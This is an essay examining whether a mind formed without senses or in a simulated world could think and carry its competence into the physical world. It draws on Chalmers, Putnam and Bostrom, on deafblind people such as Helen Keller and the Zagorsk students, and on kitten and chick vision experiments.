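- **The extended mind thesis**, which Chalmers developed with Andy Clark, holds that a tool such as a notebook can be part of somebody's mind. The argument for it compares the notebook to ordinary memory, so it assumes that some thinking happens without tools.
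- **The embodied and enactive theories** hold that thinking partly consists of bodily processes or of motor action. Chalmers cites recent reviews that favour the weak versions, and he doubts that arithmetic requires the ability to move.

Chalmers calls these replies "far from conclusive", and he starts with arithmetic, which is probably the easiest case for his view. Harnad disagrees even there, writing that mathematicians of opposing schools accept that rules for manipulating symbols don't determine what the symbols are intended to mean. An electronic circuit can show the same problem. If its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high, it computes "and" when high means "true", but "or" when low means "true". A pure thinker would need something to settle which of these it is thinking, and it has no outside world to do so. Chalmers answers that an abstract concept gets its content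 from its role in the thinker's reasoning. They disagree mainly about whether that role can single out one interpretation, and neither has a proof.

### What a pure thinker could think about

If pure thinkers are possible, they could think about more than arithmetic. Chalmers sees no obstacle to such a mind thinking "I think, therefore I am". It could also have concepts such as object, part, cause, law, chance and truth. With these it could form hypotheses about an outside world, such as that something causes its thoughts, or that there are quantities related by a particular law. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might even develop a small science explaining why they occur in the order they do.

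A pure thinker, a mind that has never had senses, couldn't fully grasp red, pain or loudness. Chalmers compares it to Mary, an imaginary scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He thinks it would also have an incomplete grasp of walking and dancing, and wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. Space is harder to classify, because a pure thinker could learn geometry as mathematics, but Chalmers suspects that part of the ordinary concept of space comes from perceiving it. A pure thinker couldn't think "that cup", because it has never perceived a cup, and it would have no concept of Barack Obama, because nothing connects it to him.

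Chalmers therefore expects pure thinkers to be mostly "structuralist" thinkers, who know the world only as a pattern of relations. But a purely structural thought can be true too easily, a problem the mathematician Max Newman raised for Bertrand Russell's theory of perception in 1928. For example, the claim that some relation puts five things in order is true of any five things, since one can always list them. Including cause and law among the structural concepts helps, because the claim that a law produces that order can be false.

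Language would add a great deal to what a mind without senses could think about. Chalmers describes a "pure thinker/talker", which receives and produces sentences but has no other senses. If enough people told it about Obama, it could think about Obama, much as people today can think about Aristotle. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers 2023), he makes the same point more briefly and suggests that text from the world may itself be a kind of grounding. He claims only that a lack of senses isn't enough to show that language models can't think, not that they do.

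Several writers hold views that conflict with this. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs goals, and that goals need some states to be better than others. They argue that a system that only manipulates symbols can't rank states without an environment. If so, a pure thinker might be able to predict but not want anything. But their "environment" can be digital, and a mind that tries to prove theorems could rank its attempts with a built-in proof checker. The disagreement may be mostly about whether the checker counts as part of the mind.

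*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes the much more radical position that even a robot's sensors and body wouldn't give a computer's symbols meaning. Drawing on Searle and others, it argues that turning continuous physical forces into digital symbols cuts the link to the world, and that meaning requires a living thing's metabolic stake in its own survival. If this is right, a robot in a real kitchen understands no more than a program in a simulated one, so the argument doesn't support the idea that physical experience would help an AI. Ma and Narayanan reply to similar theories that survival is just a long and difficult goal, and that a digital environment could contain other goals that are just as hard. That may be a good answer about intelligence, but it doesn't address meaning.

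The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan doubts that words for minds apply in such remote cases. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in tracing words such as "conscious" to the life that people share in a common world. He argues that the concept of consciousness wouldn't apply to an entity if nobody could find a way to be with it in such a world, however complex its behaviour was. Chalmers supposes that pure thinkers are conscious, but a mind with no outputs would be extremely hard to meet. Shanahan admits that people in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods, so the ordinary use of these words may be more flexible than his argument suggests.

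### Brains in vats

A mind raised in a simulation has plenty of inputs, but its thoughts may not be about anything in our world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that resemblance isn't enough for a word or picture to be about something. In Jumbly Grindrod's version of his example, an ant crawling on a beach happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", but it hasn't said anything about Nero.

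Putnam's best-known example, from 1975, is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of either liquid, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have been in exactly the same internal state. But Putnam argued that "water" meant H2O when the person on Earth said it and XYZ when their double did, because those were the liquids each had dealt with.

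In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied this to a brain that has always lived in a vat, where a computer supplies all its experiences. The brain's word "tree" has never had any connection with trees, so at most it refers to whatever in the computer produces the tree experiences. Its word "vat" likewise doesn't refer to the vat that holds the brain, so when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is wrong. People who are not in vats would also be wrong to think this, so Putnam concluded that the sentence is false whoever thinks it. He supposed that the machinery had come about by accident, because a programmer who knew about real trees might indirectly connect the brain's word to them.

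The argument doesn't cover a brain that was only recently moved to a vat. That brain learned the word "tree" from real trees, so the word presumably still means tree. A program that moves from a simulation to a robot is in the reverse situation, because it learned its words from simulated things.

Chalmers thinks a brain in a vat can have true beliefs about its surroundings. In "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2003) and the book *Reality+* (2022), he argues that a simulated tree is a real object. It consists of data in a computer and has real effects, such as blocking the view or holding up a simulated bird. Somebody who has always lived in the simulation and believes there is a tree in the garden is right, and is mistaken only about what trees ultimately consist of, as people were before they knew about atoms. The view is controversial, because many philosophers regard a simulated tree as a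 representation of a tree or as a useful fiction. But Chalmers agrees with Putnam that the inhabitants' words refer to things in their own world.

### What happens to "water"

Suppose the frictionless world has lakes and rain. Its designers gave the liquid a volume and a temperature but no molecules. They made it put out fires and, by mistake, made its ice sink. The inhabitants call it "water". One of them moves into a robot in our world, and the robot's camera shows a glass of clear liquid on a table.

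If the program thinks "there is water in the glass", Putnam's view implies that it is wrong at first, because its word "water" still refers to the simulated liquid and the glass contains none. Its belief that its mind is separate from its body has also become false, but only because the robot carries its computer.

Other beliefs come to be about something else. "Water puts out fires" was true of the simulated liquid and stays true of it after the move. But as the program uses and talks about the liquid in our world, its word "water" gradually comes to refer to H2O. Philosophers who discuss travellers between Earth and Twin Earth call this slow switching, and they disagree about how long it takes. If somebody tells the program "we call this water" and it adopts our use of the word, the change might happen at once. After the change, "water puts out fires" is a true belief about H2O, but "ice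 sinks" has become false, though the program may not have noticed any change in what it believes.

Beliefs about structure are about the same things in both worlds. In each, two cups and two cups make four cups, and a hole in the bottom of a container causes the level inside it to fall. But a structural belief can still be wrong. The program's belief that a moving object continues until something blocks it is false in our world, even though it uses only notions of motion, contact and cause, which may apply equally well here.

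What a word refers to also depends on where the program learned it. If the developers had trained the program on human writing before they put it in the virtual world, "water" could have referred to H2O from the beginning, through the people who wrote the text. Chalmers makes this argument for his pure thinker/talkers, and says that identical ones on Earth and Twin Earth would refer to different liquids. If the program's words referred in this way, it was wrong to think that the simulated lakes contained water, and its words would need no adjustment when it arrived here.

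### Reference and competence

The robot can put out a fire with the liquid in the glass even if it is wrong about what the liquid is. Whether it succeeds depends on how closely the new liquid behaves like the old one in the ways that matter for the task, not on what the robot's word refers to. Someone from Earth who asked for water on Twin Earth would be using the wrong word for XYZ, but would still get a drink that looked and tasted right.

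A mind can also refer to things correctly without being competent to deal with them. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he relied on people who could. A mind that thinks and talks but has no senses might likewise refer to water correctly, yet fail to recognise a puddle if given a camera. Putnam's argument therefore gives little support to the claim that intelligence would fail to transfer, because correct reference may be neither necessary nor sufficient for competence in the physical world.

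Chalmers uses Mary to make a similar point about experience. When she leaves her room, she sees red for the first time and gains a new concept. If she is an ideal reasoner, he isn't sure that this would let her answer any new questions, though an ordinary human might answer some questions faster after seeing red. In his debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes behaving as if one understands from having the experience of understanding. He denies that good enough performance on cognitive tasks requires sensory grounding.

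Mary, however, answers written questions and can take as long as she likes. Shanahan points out that pausing a language model between two words for any length of time would not change its output, whereas a cook's brain has to keep up with what is happening in the pan. A simulated world can be paused while its inhabitants think. A mind from such a simulation could have perfectly accurate beliefs about boiling milk and still react too slowly to keep it from boiling over.

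### Whether our own world is the basic one

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, from 2003, raises the possibility that humans are in the program's original position. An ancestor simulation is a simulation of a civilisation's own past that is detailed enough for its inhabitants to be conscious. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that become able to run such simulations, and N the average number that each of those runs. If simulated and unsimulated histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

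fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in 1,000 gets that far and each of those runs 100,000 simulations, fN is 100 and about 99% of people are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true, but didn't claim to know which: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none that do are interested in running such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

If we are in an ancestor simulation, human intelligence developed inside a simulated world, so intelligence at that level doesn't require contact with the basic physical world. But Bostrom assumes that a computer can produce conscious minds, and that a simulation can leave out most microscopic detail as long as nobody inside would notice. People who accept the physical-only claim may reject either assumption, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds. They could also reply that an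 ancestor simulation copies its makers' past, so somebody had to have contact with the physical world to build it.

The argument does show that "physical" needs a definition. It could mean the most basic level of reality, in which case nobody knows whether humans have ever had contact with it. Or it could mean the world that physicists study, in which case our experience is physical even if a computer is producing it. On Chalmers's view, if we lived in such a simulation, our water would still be water and chemists would be right that it is H2O, though hydrogen would ultimately consist of data.

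### The limits of conceivability

Even if a pure thinker is possible, training might not be able to produce one. The floating man comes into existence fully developed, and the AI mathematician can already do arithmetic when Chalmers introduces it. Chalmers mentions a similar case from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which a being comes into existence with no history of sensing but is internally just like a thinker who has lost their senses. Such a being might well think, but it starts with the internal organisation that learning normally produces. Chalmers considers it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think.

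Conceiving of possible worlds also can't establish the facts about a particular one. A pure thinker might work out the physics of both a frictionless world and one with friction, but without observations it couldn't determine which one contained the kitchen. By examining its own thoughts, it could learn something about whatever was running them, but probably nothing about cups. It could be far better than any human at mathematics and still fall short of superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, since many of the domains that interest people depend on facts about a particular world. If somebody then connected it to a camera and an arm, it is as easy to imagine it needing ten pushes of a cup to catch up as ten million.

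## Helen Keller and other deafblind people

Thought experiments don't settle how much a mind with few senses would learn, but there are detailed records of people who could neither see nor hear. The best known is Helen Keller, an American author born in Alabama in 1880, who lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. A mind from another world might be like Keller before anyone taught her, capable but cut off. Her later success might instead show that a mind needs only a very narrow connection to the world.

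### Keller before and after the pump

Keller's family told her that she had walked on her first birthday and could already say a few words. In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller recalls that she lost all of this speech except "wah-wah", her sound for water, which she kept using until she learned to spell the word.

Over the next five years she invented signs. To ask for bread, she mimed cutting and buttering it. For ice cream, she turned an imaginary freezer handle and shivered. When she wanted to hunt for guinea-fowl eggs, she put her cupped hands on the ground, and her friend Martha Washington, the cook's daughter, understood. She could fold the laundry and pick out her own clothes. She once locked her mother in the pantry for three hours and sat outside, laughing as she felt the pounding on the door. On a train when she was about six, she noticed that a doll made of towels had no eyes,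 so she pulled two beads off her aunt's cape and got her aunt to sew them on.

She also knew that other people had something she lacked. She had felt their lips moving and tried moving her own, and when nothing happened she kicked and screamed until she was exhausted. By the time she was six, she had these outbursts every day.

Anne Sullivan arrived in March 1887, aged 20, from the Perkins Institution, a school for the blind in Boston. She had been almost totally blind before she regained some sight. She spelled words into Keller's hand with the manual alphabet, in which each letter is a hand shape, and gave her a doll or a piece of cake when Keller spelled its name back. When Sullivan soon tried to teach her "card", Keller stopped after the first two letters and used her sign for eating. Sullivan concluded that Keller associated the letters with cake but had no idea that they were its name.

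The famous scene at the water pump took place on 5 April, and Sullivan described it in a letter that day. Keller had been mixing up "mug" and "milk", and mimed drinking when she spelled either word. Sullivan took her to the pump, had her hold a mug under the spout, and spelled "water" into her free hand as the water ran over the other one. Keller dropped the mug and stood still. Then she asked for the names of the ground, the pump and the trellis, and finally for Sullivan's name. Within a few hours she had learned 30 new words. In an account written some 15 years later, Keller said that she had confused "mug" with "water", and that at the pump she felt "a misty consciousness as of something forgotten".

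The change was probably less sudden than it sounds. Sullivan's list of the words Keller knew on 31 March, before she went to the pump, has 18 nouns and three verbs. It includes "water", which she could already spell, and four words she had asked for herself (eye, finger, toe and head). At the pump, she seems to have grasped that everything has a name.

Keller's progress afterwards was fast but not miraculous. Sullivan decided to spell whole sentences into her hand, as people talk to a baby, and by 24 April Keller knew more than 100 words. She still used them one at a time. "Milk" with a gesture meant "give me more milk", and Sullivan was annoyed when a Boston newspaper reported that Keller was talking fluently. Abstract words took longer. Keller asked whether love was the smell of violets, and then whether it was the warmth of the sun. She learned "think" while puzzling over a mistake in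 a string of beads, when Sullivan touched her forehead and spelled the word. Keller graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904.

Sullivan had lived in the same house as an earlier deafblind student, Laura Bridgman, for six years and had read Samuel Gridley Howe's reports on teaching her. Bridgman, born in New Hampshire in 1829, lost her sight, her hearing and most of her smell and taste to scarlet fever at the age of two. Howe, the director of the Perkins Institution, began teaching her in 1837 by sticking labels with raised letters onto objects such as spoons and keys. At first she only memorised which label belonged where, but later she realised that she could use words to tell people what she was thinking. She learned to read, write and converse almost entirely by touch, so smell can't be essential for learning language, although Keller relied on it heavily.

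### A capable mind that nobody can reach

A supporter of the failed-transfer claim might expect a program from a simulated world to be much like Keller at six when it entered the physical world. It could do a great deal, but nobody could tell, and it would be of little use until somebody found a way to communicate with it.

Keller's case is a reasonable warning about testing. Some of her relatives doubted that anyone could teach her, and before she learned language she would have scored nothing on any test that used words. Only somebody who watched her with keys and beads would have seen how capable she was. People who test a program just after it arrives in a new environment could underestimate it in the same way.

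The analogy fails in a more important way, because Keller had always lived in our world. She knew that a cup stays where you put it and that a key locks a door. When she learned the words for these things, she attached them to what she already understood. The program from the frictionless world could have the reverse problem, because it might share a language with us from the start but have learned physical laws that don't hold here. Keller's childhood is therefore evidence only about minds that lack a way to communicate.

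### A narrow channel

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) used Keller to argue the opposite. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggested building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes. He thought this didn't matter much, because Keller's example showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other".

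Turing also saw that rewards and punishments carry too little information to teach with on their own. A pupil taught only this way can't receive more information than the total number of rewards and punishments, so learning a poem would take an impractical number of them. He wanted a separate channel for language. Sullivan's early lessons had one, since Keller received the letters through her hand and the cake showed only that she had spelled a word correctly.

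However, Keller could also feel the things that words named. At the pump, she felt the word spelled into one hand and the water running over the other. A program that receives only text gets only the word. Turing didn't claim that such a program would learn as well as Keller did. He thought it was also worth trying to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

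Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, applied the analogy to language models in a 2021 essay, *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, which also appeared in a journal the next year (Agüera y Arcas, 2022). The essay quotes a 1929 magazine article in which Keller described her private colour scheme. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. She had one red for the warm blood of a healthy body and another for hell and hate. Coolness brought out smells that made her think of green.

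He compares this with an answer from LaMDA, a Google chatbot, which said that its favourite smells were a spring shower and the desert after rain. Although LaMDA had no nose, Agüera y Arcas argues that it had a rich set of associations from language and, through language, other people's experience. He thinks Keller's sense of colour was similar. In his view, a neural network can learn concepts from any input that contains the right patterns, whether it comes "from eyes, fingertips, or text".

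He also suggests that a science fiction novel could describe a universe with unfamiliar physics in enough detail for readers to develop intuitions about how things work there. If he is right, a program from the frictionless world could prepare for ours by reading about it. But the novel's readers would already know what pushing and falling are like in at least one world.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell read Keller's article quite differently. TechTalks' *How can we tell if artificial intelligence understands our language?* quotes Mitchell's reply that the passage shows "how embodied her understanding of color is", because Keller connects colours to smells, textures and temperatures. Mitchell seems right about most of the passage, since Keller had felt the cheek and the breeze. But Keller could not have learned by touch that cheeks are pink and grass is green, so she must have learned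 those pairings from other people's words. Her body supplied the experience of the cheek and language connected it to the colour, whereas LaMDA had only the connection from language.

Mitchell argued more broadly that understanding language requires understanding the world, which a machine can't learn to do from language alone. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021), she gives the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going slower". To understand it, she says, a reader has to know that vehicles are objects that move around in the world with people driving them, which hardly anybody writes down. Keller had travelled by train and played with the conductor's ticket punch before she knew a word for any of it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell said she "never would've dreamed" that AI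 developers would get as far as they did by training models on language and images.

Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev reply to Agüera y Arcas at greater length in the Philosophy Now article *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?* They argue that Keller succeeded because she used and developed her remaining senses, and because humans inherit a readiness for language. They add that deafblind people start with gestures and touch and keep using them even after they master speech or braille. They also doubt that a computer with a camera experiences anything, but that objection is about consciousness rather than competence.

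### The first 19 months

Chalmers doesn't count Keller as a pure thinker, and he also points out that she was not born deaf or blind. TechTalks wrongly states that she was. The error matters because Keller could see and hear for her first 19 months, and a baby learns a great deal in that time.

Sullivan's letters contain some evidence of how much speech Keller understood before her illness. While working out how to teach Keller, Sullivan watched Keller's cousin, who was about 15 months old. The child could point to her nose, chin and ear when asked, and she obeyed requests such as "shut the door", though Sullivan had never heard her say any of these words. Keller was four months older than this when she fell ill, so she had probably understood plenty of speech. The forgotten thing she sensed at the pump may have been her old word for water.

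Keller was unsure what she had kept from the months when she could see and hear. She wrote that the darkness could not wholly blot out her early glimpses of fields and sky, but also that she forgot things had ever been different. She warned that fact and fancy looked alike in her earliest memories. Nobody can work out how much those months contributed to her later development, so she is a poor test of whether a mind could start from touch alone.

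### Words for things she couldn't see or hear

The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield argues in Big Think that there are two routes to meaning. One can learn that spiders go with webs by seeing a spider in its web, or by noticing how people use the two words. Most people use both routes, while a chatbot trained only on text has just the second. Summerfield concedes that the pump scene seems to favour sensory grounding, but he points out that plenty of words, such as "square root" and "gamma radiation", don't refer to anything people can sense, and that Keller understood "cloud", "birdsong" and "red". He adds that if words got their meaning only from sensation, people with fewer senses would understand less of what they say, which he considers both unjust and false.

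Keller's vocabulary is a good argument against the idea that each word needs its own sensation. But she could learn "cloud" from other words because she had already learned "rain" from sensation, much as Harnad's system could recognise a zebra once it knew horses and stripes. Her vocabulary doesn't show that a mind that has never learned a word from sensation could learn words from other words.

Other people suspected that her visual words meant nothing to her. In the 1930s the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who was blind himself, called such use of words "verbalism". He complained that schools taught blind children to describe the world in sighted people's words instead of drawing on their own experience, and he criticised Keller's writing as an example. An episode from her childhood gave such critics some support. When she was 11, she wrote "The Frost King", a story about how the autumn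 leaves got their colours. It closely resembled a published story by Margaret Canby, which somebody had apparently read to her about three years before. Keller did not remember Canby's story and believed that hers was original.

Keller had answered earlier critics of this kind in *The World I Live In* (1908). She explained that she could understand how scarlet differs from crimson because she knew that an orange doesn't smell like a grapefruit. She knew from smell how two sensations of the same kind can be similar but distinct. She was claiming to know how colours relate to one another, which could be true even if she had no idea what red looks like. Psychologists have since tested what blind people know about colour.

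Visual words were also sometimes useful to Keller. As a child she was sitting in a tree when the air suddenly lost its warmth, and she knew that the sky was black because heat "meant light to me". She also recognised the smell that comes before a thunderstorm. She was right about both the sky and the storm, so the word "black" had meaning for her, though it wouldn't have helped her choose between two reels of thread by colour.

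### The Zagorsk students

The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov made far stronger claims about deafblind people than anyone made about Keller. A home for deafblind children opened in Zagorsk, near Moscow, in 1963, with the psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov as its scientific director. Ilyenkov joined the project in 1967. Four of its students, Sergei Sirotkin, Natalia Korneeva, Alexander Suvorov and Yuri Lerner, later graduated in psychology from Moscow State University.

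Ilyenkov wrote in 1977 that such a child starts with only a few bodily needs, and that no mind develops on its own, so the teacher has to create one. He and his supporters, along with Soviet newspapers and officials, said the four students had been deaf and blind from birth. They took this as proof that upbringing alone forms a personality and that genes play no part. If the story had been true, it would have been much better evidence than Keller's life that touch and a good teacher are enough, because Keller could see and hear for her first 19 months.

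It was false. In *To the 50th anniversary of debates with E.V. Ilyenkov*, the philosopher David Dubrovsky (2023) recalls that one of the students' teachers came to him because she objected to Ilyenkov's methods and his concealment of the facts. She helped him see the records of the Institute of Defectology, the research institute that supported the students' studies. All four students had lost their sight and hearing after learning to speak. Lerner was 17 when he came to Zagorsk and had finished the third grade of an ordinary school. Two of the four still had some hearing and the other two some sight, and both Suvorov and Lerner could travel around Moscow alone on public transport.

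Dubrovsky had been arguing with Ilyenkov in print since the late 1960s, so he is hardly neutral. But Sirotkin, one of the four, co-wrote the main paper in the 1989 conference volume that exposed the story, and the institute's director publicly supported that paper.

Ilyenkov also had a theory of how language begins, which doesn't depend on when the four students lost their senses. He set it out in notes for a 1973 talk, published in 2021 as *On the Work of Meshcheryakov*. A deafblind child first learns to do something with an object, such as eating with a spoon, and then makes the same movement without the spoon, as a gesture. The gesture stands for both the spoon and eating, and the child can separate the two only later, with words. New signs fill in steps between being hungry and being fed, such as washing or putting on a bib, rather than piling up one by one. Ilyenkov thought that teachers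 had to start from a bodily need, and that those who began by drilling children in good manners would fail.

Keller's early years fit this theory surprisingly well. Her sign for bread was the action of preparing it, and she confused "mug" and "milk" because she used both for drinking. But she invented her signs before any trained teacher arrived, which counts against Ilyenkov's other claim, that no mind develops unless a teacher forms it. His defenders could reply that her mother had been teaching her informally, or that her mind had already formed in her first 19 months, before she became deafblind.

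In another of Ilyenkov's examples, a deafblind girl named Yulia walked through a ravine with a complicated shape and afterwards made a fairly accurate plasticine model of it. Ilyenkov argued that she was modelling the path her body had taken, which had the same shape as the ravine. If so, she had learned the layout of a place far too big to touch all at once. But she learned it by walking through it, which a program that receives only text cannot do.

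The philosopher A. D. Maidansky, who edited the notes and defends Ilyenkov, concedes that cases like these can hardly decide between theories. Ivan Sokolyansky, who taught Yulia, had started from a theory of reflexes, and another of his pupils, Olga Skorokhodova, became a researcher and wrote a book. Meshcheryakov also succeeded, with a different theory. Maidansky also doubts that language always starts with gestures about objects. Other psychologists think that ordinary babies first communicate through emotional responses to adults, whereas deafblind children had to learn everyday facial expressions using language and masks they could touch.

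### Brains, bodies and teachers

Marie Heurtin, a Frenchwoman born in 1885, may be the closest real case to what the Soviet newspapers described. By the usual account, she was deafblind from birth, and a nun near Poitiers began teaching her to sign when she was ten and later taught her to read braille. One such person is enough to show that a human can learn language without ever having seen or heard anything.

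But Heurtin and everyone else in these records had a human brain, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about other kinds of learner. If Sullivan had spelled 60 words a minute into Keller's hand for ten hours every day from 1887 until Keller graduated in 1904, the total would have been about 220 million words. Developers now train language models on trillions. Keller's channel was narrow, but her brain must have had a strong inductive bias, from evolution and perhaps from her first 19 months. A program without that bias might learn very little from the same 220 million words.

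These people also had bodies that could walk, smell or at least touch, in the same physical world that their teachers were describing. Because they all had physical experience, and there is no comparable person who went without it, their lives can't show whether a mind needs it. For the same reason, their lives aren't evidence for or against either the physical-only claim or the rich-simulation claim.

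Keller's progress also depended on Sullivan, who could guess that a six-year-old would work for cake, and that a child who kept pointing at things wanted to know what they were called. When Sullivan spelled "water" at the pump, they could both feel what she meant. A program that moved here from a simulated world could also have a patient teacher and stand with her at the same pump, but the teacher might have no idea what the program wanted or what it was paying attention to. If its old world had no liquids, it might think the word meant the spout or the cold.

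## Experiments on animals and people with restricted or late senses

Experimenters can control what a young animal sees, unlike what Helen Keller saw and heard before her illness, and they can test people within days of an operation that gives them sight. Some of the animals grew up in artificial worlds and then had to cope with different ones, which is close to the situation of Chalmers's programs.

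### Kittens in a carousel and in striped cylinders

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether a kitten can learn to use its eyes without moving under its own power. They put ten pairs of kittens, one pair at a time, in a small carousel inside a striped cylinder. One kitten walked in a harness while the other rode in a gondola that copied the first one's movements, so both saw much the same thing. Eight of the pairs had lived in complete darkness until then, and all the kittens spent three hours a day in the carousel and the rest of the day in the dark.

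After about 30 hours of this, the walkers stretched out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and they avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The passengers did neither. They had seen as much as the walkers but had not learned how their own movements changed what they saw. After two days of running freely in a lit room, the passengers passed both tests.

This experiment supports the conclusion that watching is a poor substitute for acting. Many writers cite it as evidence that a mind needs a body, but a program can act in a simulated world too. The passengers may also just have been bored. The psychologist Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that couldn't walk around still learned to judge depth when they had toy cars to watch.

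Blakemore and Cooper (1970), in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment*, kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a cylinder painted with black and white stripes. The stripes were vertical for one kitten and horizontal for the other, and each kitten spent almost 300 hours with them in its first five months. Afterwards, in an ordinary room, somebody held out a stick for the kittens to play with. Each kitten came and played when the stick was held in the same direction as the stripes it had seen, and looked around vacantly when the stick was held in the other direction.

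In a normal cat, each neuron in the visual cortex responds best to lines at a particular angle, and together the neurons cover every angle. Blakemore and Cooper found no neurons in either kitten that responded to lines at right angles to the stripes it had been shown. They also found no unresponsive patches of cortex, which suggests that the neurons had changed which angles they responded to rather than died. Shortly before, Hirsch and Spinelli had shown kittens vertical stripes through one eye and horizontal stripes through the other. All 21 line-sensitive neurons they recorded responded to only one eye, and all but one responded best to roughly the angle that eye had seen.

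The result came from only two kittens, and later work makes it look less extreme. Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk failed to reproduce it with striped cylinders in 1975, although they did get a similar effect with goggles. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues found that the angle a kitten had seen occupied up to twice the usual area of cortex, but that some neurons still preferred angles it had never seen. An artificial environment can therefore distort an animal's vision for a long time, but it probably doesn't make the animal completely blind to everything that environment lacked.

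### Chicks in virtual worlds

Researchers can control a chick's experience much more tightly than a kitten's. Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, don't need a mother to feed them, and become attached to the first object they see, a process called imprinting. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber with screens for walls, where the only objects are virtual. Since an imprinted chick tries to stay near its object, the researchers can tell what it recognises from where it goes.

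*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes one such experiment with 35 chicks. For the first week, each chick saw a single object that swung back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, the chick had to choose between an unfamiliar object and the familiar one, which was shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised their object from the new angles too, even when the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before.

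The group then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine, recorded 10,000 images from a virtual agent moving around in each version of it, and trained neural networks on those images alone. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. Those that learned by treating images close together in time as related succeeded and failed on much the same views as the chicks. However, Pandey and colleagues tested the networks by training a simple classifier on labelled test images, which gave them extra help because the chicks never got labels.

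So a very poor environment can be enough to learn from, but what it contains matters. In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience*, chicks whose object did not move smoothly were worse at telling it from others and at recognising it from new angles than chicks whose object did. *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* reports the same kind of impairment. The objects' surfaces also matter. In three experiments in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

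It is less clear which feature of the motion is important. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* found worse recognition when the object jumped between three still images, one per second, than when it had moved smoothly in an earlier experiment. But the jumping object also showed fewer views over a smaller range of angles, so the comparison can't separate the effect of smoothness from the effect of the views, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). Wood's group had also reported that chicks prefer slowly rotating objects. Lemaire (2020) tried to reproduce this in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, but the chicks showed either no preference or a strong one for the faster object. This casts doubt on the importance of slowness, but it doesn't test smoothness.

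These experiments also tested the chicks on virtual objects, so none of them moved a chick from a virtual world to a real one. They show that details of an artificial world affect what an animal learns to see, and that those details would have been hard to guess beforehand. For example, a designer who thought shape was what mattered might well have used line drawings.

### A world where objects teleport

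Wood's group has also raised chicks in a world that breaks a law of our world, the closest animal equivalent of the frictionless world. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues studied whether chicks expect that an object still exists when they can't see it.

The researchers first raised eight chicks with an object that never went behind anything. Then two virtual screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time by the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen slid in front of the object and carried it off to one side, and seven of the eight still went to the correct place. They collected more than 700 trials from each chick, so the results for each bird are reliable.

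In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one of two screens always came out from behind the same screen. For another four, it always came out from behind the other screen, as if it had teleported. These four saw thousands of teleportations, and the rule was as predictable as the ordinary one, so they could have learned to wait by the other screen. But all eight chicks went to the screen where the object had disappeared.

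Wood and colleagues conclude that chicks hatch with an inductive bias towards lasting objects that move along continuous paths. They suggest that this bias forms in the egg, from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina much as objects cross a scene. A simpler explanation, that chicks go wherever they last saw the object, would explain the second experiment but not the results with the sliding screen in the first, where they last saw the object in the middle of the room. The bias has limits, though, because chicks develop an impaired sense of object permanence when they see an object jump about in full view.

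If the chicks had gone from the teleporting world to a farmyard, they would presumably have looked for hidden things in the right places straight away, because they had failed to learn the teleporting world's law. Evolution had prepared them for our world, and four days in another one didn't undo that. A program that formed in the teleporting world would have no such preparation unless somebody built it in. If it learned the law there better than the chicks did, it would at first do worse than they would in our world.

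### Critical periods in brains and in networks

A critical period is a stage of development when a particular kind of experience has a much larger and more lasting effect than it does later. In the standard demonstration, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one of a kitten's eyes for six days in its fourth or fifth week. Afterwards, only a fraction of the usual number of cortical neurons responded to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye for more than a year had no detectable effect. Children can develop a lazy eye in a similar way. If blurry vision in one eye goes uncorrected in early childhood, the brain comes to rely on the other eye, so glasses may not help later.

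Critical periods are usually attributed to chemical changes that make an animal's neural connections harder to alter as it ages. Nothing similar has to happen in a computer, where developers can keep a network's weights adjustable for as long as they like, mix old and new training data, or restore a copy saved before a bad experience. If minds in general had critical periods, the failed-transfer claim would be much more worrying, because a program that spent its critical period in the wrong world might never recover.

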